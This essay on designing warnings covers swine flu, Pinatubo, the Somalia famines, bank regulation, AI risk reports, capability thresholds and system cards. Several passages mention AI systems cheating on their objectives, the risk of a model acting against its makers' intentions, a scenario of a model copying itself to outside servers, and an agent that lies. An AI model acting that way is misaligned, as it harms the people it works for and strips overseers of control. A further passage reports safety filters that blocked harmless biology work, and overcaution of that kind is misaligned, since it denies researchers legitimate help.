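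One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked in March what evidence would make the committee stop and store the vaccine. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have separated the decision to make the vaccine, which was urgent because manufacturers had to order eggs, from the decision to inject it, which could have waited for signs of spread. The cost-loss rule supports them. Making the vaccine cost money, but injecting some 200 million people also carried a medical risk, so it required a higher probability of spread.

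The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials halted it in December, after finding more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and in February the next health secretary dismissed Sencer. A CDC staff member told Neustadt and Fineberg that, before the campaign began, staff had discussed being accused of "crying wolf" and had concluded that they could not win either way.

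Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defended the decision thirty years later. Millar had worked on the campaign at CDC. They conceded that starting vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix alone was open to serious debate, but argued that officials should do too much rather than too little when people might die. They are right that the absence of a pandemic doesn't show the decision was wrong, since with a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic, no pandemic was by far the most likely outcome. Their principle is less convincing, because it applies equally to a risk of 20 per cent and a risk of 1 in 2,500.

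### Whether AI safety advocates cry wolf

Critics of AI safety advocates can point to some false alarms, including the dates that Good and Vinge got wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Critics also say that AI companies benefit from warnings, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and that officials who hear about extinction every year will eventually stop listening.

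Advocates reply that it's too early to judge most of their warnings. The 2023 statement on extinction risk gave no date, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 couldn't refute it. An event with a 10 per cent probability should also fail to happen nine times out of ten. They can say that the GPT-2 precaution was worth taking even at a low probability of harm, because it caused a delay of only nine months. And several of the milder predictions, such as AI systems finding ways to cheat on their objectives, have come true.

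The defence is sound on GPT-2, where the critics are judging a minor precaution only by its outcome. It is weaker on the undated warnings. A warning with no date or number can never be a false alarm, but its author can't gain credit for it either, and a sceptical official can't distinguish it from a warning about something that always seems close but never happens. It is much easier to hold Paul Christiano to his estimate of about a 10 per cent chance of takeover over the next year. If he repeated it every year for ten years and the estimates were right, the chance of no takeover in that time would be 35 per cent. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, it would be 90 per cent. Critics could fairly cite ten years without a takeover as moderate evidence against the higher figure.

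### Scoring past warnings

Someone who issues low-probability warnings expects most of them to be false alarms, and needs a way to show that the false alarms are consistent with the probabilities given. This requires recording the event, the period, the probability and the requested precaution when sending each warning. When the period ends, the warner adds what happened and publishes the result, even if it is embarrassing.

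Suppose an engineer has sent 40 warnings, each giving a 5 per cent chance that a dam would fail that winter, and two dams failed. Without the record, the engineer was wrong 38 times out of 40. With it, 5 per cent of the dams failed, as the engineer had said they would. This match between stated probabilities and events is calibration. A record also shows when the critics are right:

| Warnings sent at 5%, with no failures | Chance of this if 5% was right |
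|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 40 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

After ten warnings with no dam failure, a reader has almost no reason to distrust the engineer, but after a hundred the reader can conclude that the engineer has been exaggerating. The calculation assumes that the dams fail independently and that nobody took the precaution. If the authority lowered the reservoir, the engineer should record that case separately and look for other evidence, such as whether an inspection found the core eroding.

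Scoring also rewards experts for giving their real odds. The measure used to test national security officials squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Since the swine flu pandemic did not happen, a 10 per cent forecast of it scores 0.01 and Mathews's "will" scores 1, while "strong possibility" can't be scored at all.

Nobody can check whether a warning of human extinction was right in time for it to matter. But its author can commit to predictions about earlier events that the same reasoning implies, such as an AI system copying itself to outside servers without permission by a certain date. A good record on these predictions doesn't prove the warning is right, but it is better evidence than the author's reputation or tone.

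The evidence for publishing scores is still indirect, since the tornado surveys and the road-salting game tested other things. Trainor and colleagues point out that American forecasters have no system for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. Some of the people they surveyed thought false alarms were justified mistakes, and others thought there had never been a threat. A short notice after each false alarm, saying what the forecasters had seen and how likely they had thought a tornado was, would at least let the second group check whether there had been a threat.

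## Attaching a trigger, an owner and a required reply

An official can receive a well-written warning with a probability attached and still put off deciding what to do. Some warning systems are designed to prevent this by settling part of the decision before the danger appears. One method is to set a trigger, an observable event or measured level at which an agreed action starts. Another is to name an owner, the person or body responsible for responding. A third is an act-or-explain rule, which requires the recipient to act on a warning or state publicly why not.

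### Five alert levels at Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had not erupted for about 500 years when explosions opened new steam vents on 2 April 1991. Many local people did not believe it was a volcano. Scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) and the US Geological Survey installed instruments, but had no earlier readings for comparison. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues recall in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that they decided they could not promise a specific prediction. On 13 May they introduced five numbered alert levels instead.

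| Level | Raised in 1991 | Stated meaning | Area to evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 May | Magma probably rising; could eventually lead to an eruption | Within 10 km, as advised since April |
| 3 | 5 June | Eruption possible within two weeks if unrest keeps growing | Within 10 km |
| 4 | 7 June | Eruption possible within 24 hours | Within 20 km, at first on the west side |
| 5 | 9 June | Eruption in progress | Within 20 km on all sides |

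The first large explosion came on 12 June and the main eruption, one of the largest of the century, on 15 June.

The wording of the levels was as hedged as the Bank of England's. "Possible within 2 weeks" meant only that unrest had reached a stage at which an eruption might occur in that time. Journalists and residents first took it to mean the volcano would erupt two weeks later, and then that it would erupt sometime during the two weeks. One military commander thought Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate. When a day passed at Level 4 without an explosion, people complained that the prediction was wrong.

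The misreadings did less harm than expected because officials knew what to do at each level. They understood that Level 3 called for urgent preparations and Level 4 meant people near the volcano had to leave. Civil defence officials and military commanders had begun writing plans loosely tied to the levels soon after the scheme appeared. So a hedged warning can work if its readers have already linked it to an action.

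The scheme also had clear owners. Only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the level, while local governments and disaster councils ordered the evacuations. The American commanders at Clark Air Base made their own decision and moved 14,500 people out on 10 June. The mayor of the neighbouring city accused them of overreacting.

More than 60,000 people had left before the main eruption, which killed between 200 and 300. Punongbayan and colleagues think that over 20,000 of those who left would certainly have died had they stayed. USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago* gives a more cautious estimate of more than 5,000 lives and $250 million in property saved. About 180 of the dead were killed when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon. The scientists had shown ash on their hazard maps but treated it as a nuisance, and nobody had attached an instruction to it, such as telling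 people to leave weak buildings.

The evacuation was also less orderly than it looks in the table. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 survivors within a month of the eruption for *People's Response to Eruption Warning*. Only 58 per cent had left when and how officials advised. Another 23 per cent delayed, and 6 per cent sent some of the family away or let members return. Some had no transport, others did not want to abandon their crops at harvest time, and some thought the eruption would not reach them. All but five people eventually left. A trigger can start an evacuation, but people may still lack the transport to leave.

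### Somalia in 2011

Between August 2010 and July 2011, two early-warning services warned of a food crisis in Somalia. The American-funded FEWS NET and a United Nations (UN) unit called FSNAU issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donor governments. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) shows that funding stayed almost flat throughout. The UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July, by which time donors had given $309 million towards that year's appeal. A month later the total was $625 million. About 260,000 people died, many of them before the declaration.

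Wording may have played some part. A regional director of the UN's World Food Programme told VOA, the American broadcaster, that nobody had sounded the alarm loudly or clearly enough. One donor told Bailey that a February warning that poor rains could result in a severe crisis was "not useful to unlock resources". But the warnings grew more explicit. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) points out that in March, four months before the declaration, the services warned specifically of famine. FEWS NET is defending its own work, but the date of the warning is not in dispute.

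Bailey's interviews with 30 donor, agency and early-warning staff suggest that incentives mattered more. An official who paid to prepare for a crisis that never came could be blamed for wasting public money. One aid worker said of asking donors to pay early, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." If the official waited and the crisis came, many governments would share the blame.

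American anti-terrorism law gave donors another reason to hold back. Aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the famine areas. In Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*, the famine researcher Dan Maxwell adds that al-Shabaab had driven out major agencies, including the World Food Programme. Clearer bulletins would not have removed either obstacle. The United States partly relaxed its restrictions after the declaration, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

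*The Australian response*, an evaluation by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), acknowledges that Australia, like most donors, responded at scale only when the UN declared famine, although its staff in Nairobi had seen the situation deteriorating early in the year. That trigger comes too late to prevent a famine, because the UN declares one when at least a fifth of households already face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 per cent of people are acutely malnourished and two people in every 10,000 die each day.

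Waiting also cost more money. Bailey cites estimates that a single emergency response to drought in Wajir, a district of Kenya, would cost $257 million, against $85 million for acting early by buying some livestock before they weakened and feeding the rest. By the cost-loss rule, early action there is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis is above 85/257, or about 33 per cent. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $1,614 million and $209 million, so the threshold is about 13 per cent. Putting any value on the lives saved would lower both thresholds.

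### Somalia in 2017

Another severe drought threatened Somalia five years later, and this time donors paid before anyone declared a famine. It is hard to credit the indicators that humanitarian agencies had agreed on in 2014 to trigger early action. Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf (2019), in *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*, found that the agencies had not fully communicated, updated or used them. PreventionWeb's *From early warning to early action in Somalia* summarises a review which found broad agreement that the indicators were valuable, but also difficulty in setting up a way to hold anyone accountable for responding to them.

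Clayton and colleagues attribute the faster response largely to memories of 2011. In November 2016, 38 charities jointly called for action. In January the early-warning services raised the possibility of famine, and in March the UN secretary-general visited. By then, donors had committed or pledged half the money requested. By August they had provided $900 million, and agencies were reaching 3 million people a month.

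Conditions for delivering aid had also improved. Somalia had a functioning federal government, which had regained some areas from al-Shabaab, and more local charities could work in remote places. Some donors had committed money over several years and let agencies redirect it as the drought worsened.

A few organisations did use their own triggers. Concern Worldwide's *How a rapid response helped to avert famine in Somalia this year* reports that the charity's staff had already been responding for seven months in half of their target communities when the January alert came. Concern was judging its own programme, but this early start supports the case for local triggers that don't depend on a national declaration.

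Whether the aid prevented a famine remains disputed. Many participants thought it did, but reviewers of the response by DFID, then Britain's aid department, concluded that this is impossible to establish. Famine might not have occurred with less aid, or Somalis' own efforts might have been enough. The Somalia NGO Consortium, which commissioned the study by Clayton and colleagues, had led much of the campaigning and so had an interest in the findings. The participants still thought the response was late and that agencies should have expanded their work during 2016.

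The improvement did not last. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* describes how donors adopted a "no regret" approach in 2017, paying early even though the famine might not come, and then failed to meet the need in a later drought despite more than a year of warnings. This is what we would expect if officials had acted from memory rather than followed a rule.

### A letter to the bank's board

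British MPs proposed a different way to make sure that warnings reached someone. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers failed, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on the trouble in financial markets. King had told the Committee that the Bank of England had no instrument but speeches. The MPs thought speeches were not enough, and Hamilton (2008), in *UK Report on Financial Stability Targets FSA and Credit Rating Agencies*, sets out what they wanted instead:

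1. The Bank and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised banks, would pick the two or three most important risks and put them in a short covering letter to each institution.
2. The institution's board would discuss them.
3. The regulators would ask the institution to confirm that it had properly considered the warning.
4. The regulators would publish a commentary on the replies.

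The committee's chairman, John McFall, said regulators could no longer "hedge their bets" by throwing risks "out into the ether", The Independent reported in *MPs accuse regulators of being 'deficient'*. The MPs proposed formal acknowledgement, but said public authorities should not prescribe how a bank must react.

A letter that required a written reply would have helped get the warning noticed. In MPA's *Treasury*, a mortgage industry news report, Paul Field of the West Brom Building Society said the FSA had been warning about loose credit checks and house prices, not about how lenders funded themselves. "If it was saying this, nobody heard it," he said. Northern Rock collapsed because it relied on markets for money. A board that had to confirm in writing that it had considered the closure of those markets could not have said afterwards that nobody heard the warning.

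The proposal would have done less about incentives. The chief executives Gieve met already agreed with the Bank's warnings, and a board could have confirmed that it agreed too, then kept lending because its rivals were. The published commentary was its strongest part, because depositors and investors could have compared banks' answers.

The proposal seems to have been lost in the crisis that followed. In June 2009 King was still comparing the Bank's warnings to sermons. The next month, in UK Parliament's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009), the same committee dismissed the Treasury's planned reforms as "largely cosmetic". Several bodies were now responsible for financial stability, but it was still unclear who would make the important decisions. Parliament eventually abolished the FSA and gave the Bank powers instead of improving the letter.

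### Act or explain

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the crisis to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it. The ESRB can't give orders, but it can send recommendations to governments and supervisors. The regulation that set it up requires recipients to report what they have done and justify any inaction. The ESRB's assessors then rate action on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and judge whether an explanation for inaction is sufficient. If it isn't, the ESRB informs the EU's governments, and may do so publicly when the recommendation was public.

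This duty to reply applies to the ESRB's recommendations but not to its warnings. In 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about their housing markets. In 2019 it sent recommendations on the same subject to six of them because it thought they had not done enough. Luxembourg, one of the six, passed a law allowing limits on mortgage lending about ten weeks later. That is too little time to draft and pass such a law, so the recommendation cannot be the only cause, and the earlier warning may have contributed.

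Britain went further with the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which has had legal powers since 2013. It can direct regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on how much banks may borrow relative to their capital. It can also make recommendations to the regulators, who must comply or explain why not. In June 2014 it recommended that no more than 15 per cent of a lender's new mortgages should be at or above 4.5 times the borrower's income. The regulators had the limit in force by October.

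That is a much faster response than most warnings in this history received. It was also an easy case, because the heads of the regulators sit on the FPC and so were partly replying to their own recommendation, which specified an action and a number.

The FPC finds it harder to deal with dangers outside the banks. It worries that hedge funds buy British government bonds with money borrowed against the bonds themselves, sometimes with no safety margin. In September 2025 the Bank published ideas for reducing the danger, including a minimum margin, and market responses were mixed. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's director for financial stability, told MPs in July 2026 that doing nothing was "not really an option", but promised only an update on the Bank's thinking later in the year. Which authority could impose a rule would depend on what the rule was.

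### MPs question the governor about AI

The exchange with Benjamin took place on 14 July, at one of the Treasury Committee's regular hearings on the Bank's financial stability reports (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had written to the MPs the week before about the most advanced AI models, which can quickly find old flaws in the software that banks rely on. At the hearing, he told them that risks to financial stability had grown since January, partly for that reason.

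Bobby Dean, one of the MPs, reminded the governor that the Committee had already looked into AI in finance and had heard that the sector was perhaps under-prepared. Regulators had replied that their existing rules would cope. Dean asked what the Bank had failed to foresee. The governor answered that the pace of progress had surprised even the AI developers.

Dean also asked whether the Bank's staff could examine the technology companies on which banks depend. Benjamin said the supervisors had whole divisions of specialists and that four such companies would soon come under a new regime. He said banks were testing their own systems and preparing to repair flaws faster, but he did not say when they should be ready. Another MP, John Grady, asked who would be liable if a bank's AI agent cheated or lied. The governor gave a tentative view, and Grady asked for an answer in writing.

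This kind of follow-up has advantages over a speech, because the warner had to explain an earlier judgement in public to people who remembered it and would see him again in a few months. But the Committee can't order the Bank to do anything. The only request for a written reply was about legal liability, which the governor described as mostly a future problem, rather than the software flaws he considered urgent.

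### Actions first, then indicators, then the trigger

Drawing on flood and storm warnings, Bressan (2024), in *The power and limits of data for peace*, advises designers of warning systems, who often begin with the data, to list the available actions first and then choose the methods of analysis and the period to forecast. The EU's system for predicting wars does this reasonably well. The EU's slowest remedies, such as education and job programmes, take years to work, so the system pairs them with a model that looks one to four years ahead.

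Suppose the water authority in the dam example can inspect the core, lower the reservoir, or move families out of the flood's path. Lowering the reservoir takes ten days. The engineer decides to measure the rate of seepage because it would change early enough to allow a response and would be hard to dispute. At similar dams, seepage doubled about every five days, and failure became likely at 80 litres a minute.

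The authority can find the trigger by working backwards. Seepage doubles twice in ten days, so the authority must start lowering the reservoir by the time seepage reaches 20 litres a minute. If its managers need another five days to meet and agree, the trigger has to be 10 litres a minute.

The engineer should also check that the trigger isn't too sensitive. Lowering the reservoir is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 2 per cent, so a trigger of 10 litres a minute is justified if 5 per cent of the dams that reached it went on to fail, but would waste the authority's money if only 1 per cent did. In that case, the authority could let one duty manager make the decision on the spot. This would save the five days and allow it to wait until 20 litres, a level that fewer harmless cases would reach. Naming an owner in advance therefore reduces false alarms as well as delay.

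| Seepage, litres a minute | Action | Owner | If the owner does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Inspect the core | Chief engineer | Write to the authority's board within two days |
| 20 | Lower the reservoir by three metres | Duty manager | Publish the reason the same day |
| 40 | Move families out of the flood's path | Police commander | Publish the reason at once |

Starting with the inspection follows Bailey's advice to donors to begin with "no regret" steps and agree on the later, more expensive ones in advance. Bailey also found that in some agencies nobody could tell who had decided not to respond to a warning, or whether anyone had made a decision at all. Field staff would forward a warning by email and feel their responsibility had ended.

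Pinatubo is a partial exception to this order of work, since the scientists wrote the alert levels before the authorities had written most of their plans. This worked because the main action, evacuation, was obvious. Even so, by the scientists' own account, the preparations barely kept ahead of the volcano.

### Late triggers, moved triggers and token replies

The most common fault is setting the trigger too late. The famine declaration is the clearest case, and the World Bank's pandemic scheme did the same in 2019. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, find that systems for preventing wars often start only when a crisis is imminent and de-escalation is the only option left. Late triggers appeal to officials because a disaster that has already started can't be a false alarm. A designer can check for this fault by asking what the action would still achieve on the day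 the trigger is reached.

People are also tempted to move a trigger when they reach it. On 3 June 1991 the scientists at Pinatubo discussed going to Level 3. They were afraid of raising a false alarm, and the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks, so they waited for clearer signs and raised the level two days later. Their criteria were phrases such as "relatively high and increasing unrest", so waiting broke no rule. The delay turned out not to matter, but the main eruption came only twelve days after that discussion. A measurable threshold would have made the choice to wait visible. AI developers face the same temptation with the thresholds in their safety frameworks, since the company that sets a threshold also bears the consequences of crossing it.

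Some triggers need changing. In July 1992 lava began to build a dome in Pinatubo's crater. Because this was technically an eruption, PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5 and kept it there for months, while residents could see nothing happening. One town's officials, expecting a repeat of 1991, ordered villages outside the danger zone to evacuate. That December, after the dome had stopped growing, PHIVOLCS reserved Level 5 for large explosions and replaced "24 hours" with "hours to days". It changed the rules after the episode and published the new ones, which is very different from changing rules on the day they become inconvenient.

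The rule for ending an alert needs the same care. Volcanoes often go quiet just before they erupt, so the Pinatubo scheme required a week's wait before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3. Without such a rule, people could argue for sending everyone home after the first calm day.

An act-or-explain rule fails when the recipient can satisfy it with a token reply. A bank could have answered the Treasury Committee's proposed letter with "The board has considered these risks and is satisfied with its controls," and in 2006 that would have been true of most banks. Longer replies can also be self-serving. Some investors told the Bank of England that a minimum safety margin on bond-backed loans would make it harder for the government to borrow. Stephen Blyth, an FPC member who used to trade in that market, told MPs that this was "a very effective lobbying argument" and that he would have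 made it in his old job.

A useful explanation includes a reason that could be proved wrong and a condition that would change the decision. The water authority might write, "We are not lowering the reservoir, because Tuesday's inspection found the core sound. We will lower it if seepage passes 30 litres a minute." The engineer can check the inspection, the town can ask for the seepage figures, and if the dam fails at 35 litres a minute with the reservoir still full, people will know who decided not to lower it.

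## Writing and judging AI risk reports

Each row of the water authority's table gives a measured level, an action and an owner. Current AI risk reports seldom give all three, and some of the omissions are deliberate.

### Advice without recommendations

The broadest of these reports is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Governments commissioned the series at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, and its advisory panel has members from over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

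Bengio and colleagues wrote the International AI Safety Report to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to arrive. Governments that act early may get stuck with measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

| Subject | Wording in the summary | What a policymaker can do with it |
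|---|---|---|
| Progress to 2030 | "Plausible" that it slows, continues or speeds up | Very little, since this excludes nothing |
| Biological weapons | Developers "could not exclude" that models might help novices | Ask what the developers did about it |
| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities" | Ask which result would change the answer |
| Work | AI "will likely" automate many cognitive tasks | Start planning |

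Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific in the chapters, where they added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that range from stagnation to faster progress.

"Could not exclude" is as vague as "cannot be ruled out" was in the letter about the dam, yet in 2025 it led to action. Several developers could not show that their new models were unable to help novices build weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. Those companies had a rule that required precautions unless a model was proven safe. A minister who reads the same words has no such rule, and may reasonably conclude that nobody has found any danger.

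The writing team had full control of the content and chose not to recommend specific policies. One advantage is that experts from rival countries can agree on evidence more easily than on laws. The choice also fits Meyer and Otto's advice that warners without credible recommendations should stick to good reporting. But the report is addressed to "policymakers" in general, and none of them has to reply.

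The dilemma is also less stark than it sounds, because governments can do something between acting now and waiting: agree in advance which evidence would trigger which action. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions "if-then" commitments of this kind in a foreword.

An annual report on AI also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a model that had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control should have included a date after which readers should no longer rely on it.

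### How a capability threshold works

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Many also have a safety framework, a standing policy on what to do as models become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities in advance and commit the developer to certain safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon of catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need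 to create a new weapon.

Before a release, staff and outside experts test the model, and the company judges whether it has crossed a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The company used filters to block dangerous requests as they arrived, controlled who could be exempt from the filters, and protected the model against theft. It called the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

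A threshold like this is harder to apply than 20 litres of seepage a minute, because no gauge can measure "significantly help". Anthropic has also moved away from treating thresholds as yes-or-no tests. Version 3.0 of its framework, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on overall judgements of risk, as *Section 2*, from the same online summary, explains. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. One reason for relying on judgement is that the strongest models get nearly full marks on many tests, so those tests can't measure how far the models' abilities exceed them. Relying on judgement also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken a promise.

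The safeguards have drawbacks too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic changed the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work. The filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right under the cost-loss rule, since refusing to answer a researcher's harmless question also causes a loss.

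### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms. Fable is public and has safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos mostly lacks those safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Anthropic has judged each Mythos model so far to be below the CB-2 threshold, with varying confidence. In June it wrote that this judgement was "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for any earlier model, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter. The hedge was useful because readers could see from it that the margin was shrinking.

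Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's testers gave teams of experts two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, and concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

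In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, and thought this model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But he objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have crossed it. He also worried that, because each model is a little better than the last, testers could keep finding "a modest improvement" until a model that overcomes the old weaknesses surprises them.

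The first doubt seems easy to fix. Before the next round of tests, Anthropic could commit to treating a feasibility score of 5, or a saving of 30 working days, as crossing the threshold. These numbers are invented, and real ones would also be partly arbitrary, but it would be visible if Anthropic later ignored them. The second doubt is harder to fix, because a fixed score helps only if the tests measure the ability that matters. The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the tests also depend heavily on human participants. This makes them difficult to repeat often, and sixteen people per scenario is a small sample.

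*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes a related proposal that developers set several smaller steps below each threshold, with partial evidence being enough to reach one. This resembles the alert levels at Pinatubo. Anthropic already does something similar informally, since it added protections against CB-2 dangers to the June models while judging that they fell short of the CB-2 threshold.

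In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way round it. Mowshowitz also expected developers to act if a model was plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. These decisions would often be sensible, but a threshold doesn't work as a trigger if the developer overrides it whenever they disagree with it. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count.

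Headline wording has also caused trouble. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its June system card, which had rated the risk of the model acting against its makers' intentions as "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low". Publishing a dated correction was good practice, but without numbers nobody outside the company could tell how much the correction mattered, or how much the risk had changed by November, when the rating for Mythos 5.2 was "low".

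### Who has to answer

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the leading developers with clear triggers, named decision-making bodies, and promises to withhold a model until the required safeguards are ready. But nobody has agreed what governments, cloud providers or hospitals would do when a developer reaches one of those triggers, so in a crisis they would be discussing it for the first time.

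Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. A government body would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and each organisation would file the level at which it would act, what it would do and how much money it had set aside. An organisation that failed to act at its own declared level could forfeit a bond. Mengesha admits that companies may resist, since vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators. In experiments modelled on climate change, people stopped contributing to a shared defence when they didn't know where the danger point was, even if they all wanted it to succeed. Publishing the plans would remove some of that uncertainty, but it would not reveal where the danger point is.

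Governments sometimes step in without such a register. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and some American organisations regained access after the US government approved it. The government used export controls and has not published its framework for evaluating models.

The companies' other public writing is no clearer about who answers for harm. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) closely read 75 safety documents by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They distinguished responsibility, a duty to prevent harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies shared responsibility widely, asking users not to trust the models too much, governments to act promptly, and outside researchers to help. They were vague about who would face consequences when something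 went wrong. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

De and colleagues set out to examine corporate power, and another reader might see some of their passages as merely polite. Their sample came from the top 25 search results for each company and predates the 2026 system cards. Still, Mengesha started from the safety frameworks, used a different method, and found much the same gap.

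### Boilerplate in annual reports

Companies that only use AI write about its risks too. British companies have to describe their principal risks every year, and Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, analysed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. A keyword search found passages about AI. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then picked out those that described AI as a risk and rated each on a three-level scale:

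- Boilerplate could appear in any company's report. Their example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business."
- A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as AI regulation affecting compliance, but not how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it.
- A substantive passage describes both. In their example, a company has set aside £5 million to make three AI systems comply with EU law by a given date.

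| Year | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports whose AI risk passages are mainly substantive |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, about 11 per cent were mostly boilerplate, 79 per cent were moderate and 10 per cent were substantive. The typical company knows roughly where its risk lies, but its report doesn't explain how that risk could cause harm or what the company would do about it.

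These figures probably understate how much useful detail the reports contain, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A company with one excellent paragraph and two vague ones counts as moderate. The ratings are also approximate. The program found 97 per cent of the risk passages that a human reader had marked, but nearly one in five of the passages it labelled as risks were not. Only one person marked the passages, and the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

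A more basic limit is that the scale gives higher ratings for detail about what a company is doing. The £5 million example would get the top rating even though it gives no probability and doesn't describe who would be hurt.

Jaworski and Sutton suggest that boards may be vague because they do not know enough yet, because they mention AI only to show regulators that they have noticed it, or because being specific could invite lawsuits or frighten investors. If lack of knowledge is the reason, the writing should improve with experience, but among reports that mention AI risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10 per cent since 2023. That fits the other explanations better, and rules that require detail would address them more directly than advice on writing.

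### Hedged or urgent, catastrophic or concrete

Some campaigners think the real problem with AI warnings is their tone, and that talk of extinction puts people off. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

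An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

The method makes respondents choose between messages, so they can't rate everything highly. But it measures each message only against the others, so the message that came last may still persuade many people. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were testing slogans rather than explanations.

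Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction warnings had failed to stir the public, but ten months later Jacob Coxon's resignation post about extinction risk drew a huge audience. This counts partly against their theory, which can explain it to some extent because incidents that summer had made the danger less abstract. They make a similar exception for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, whose audience included many people who remembered bombed cities.

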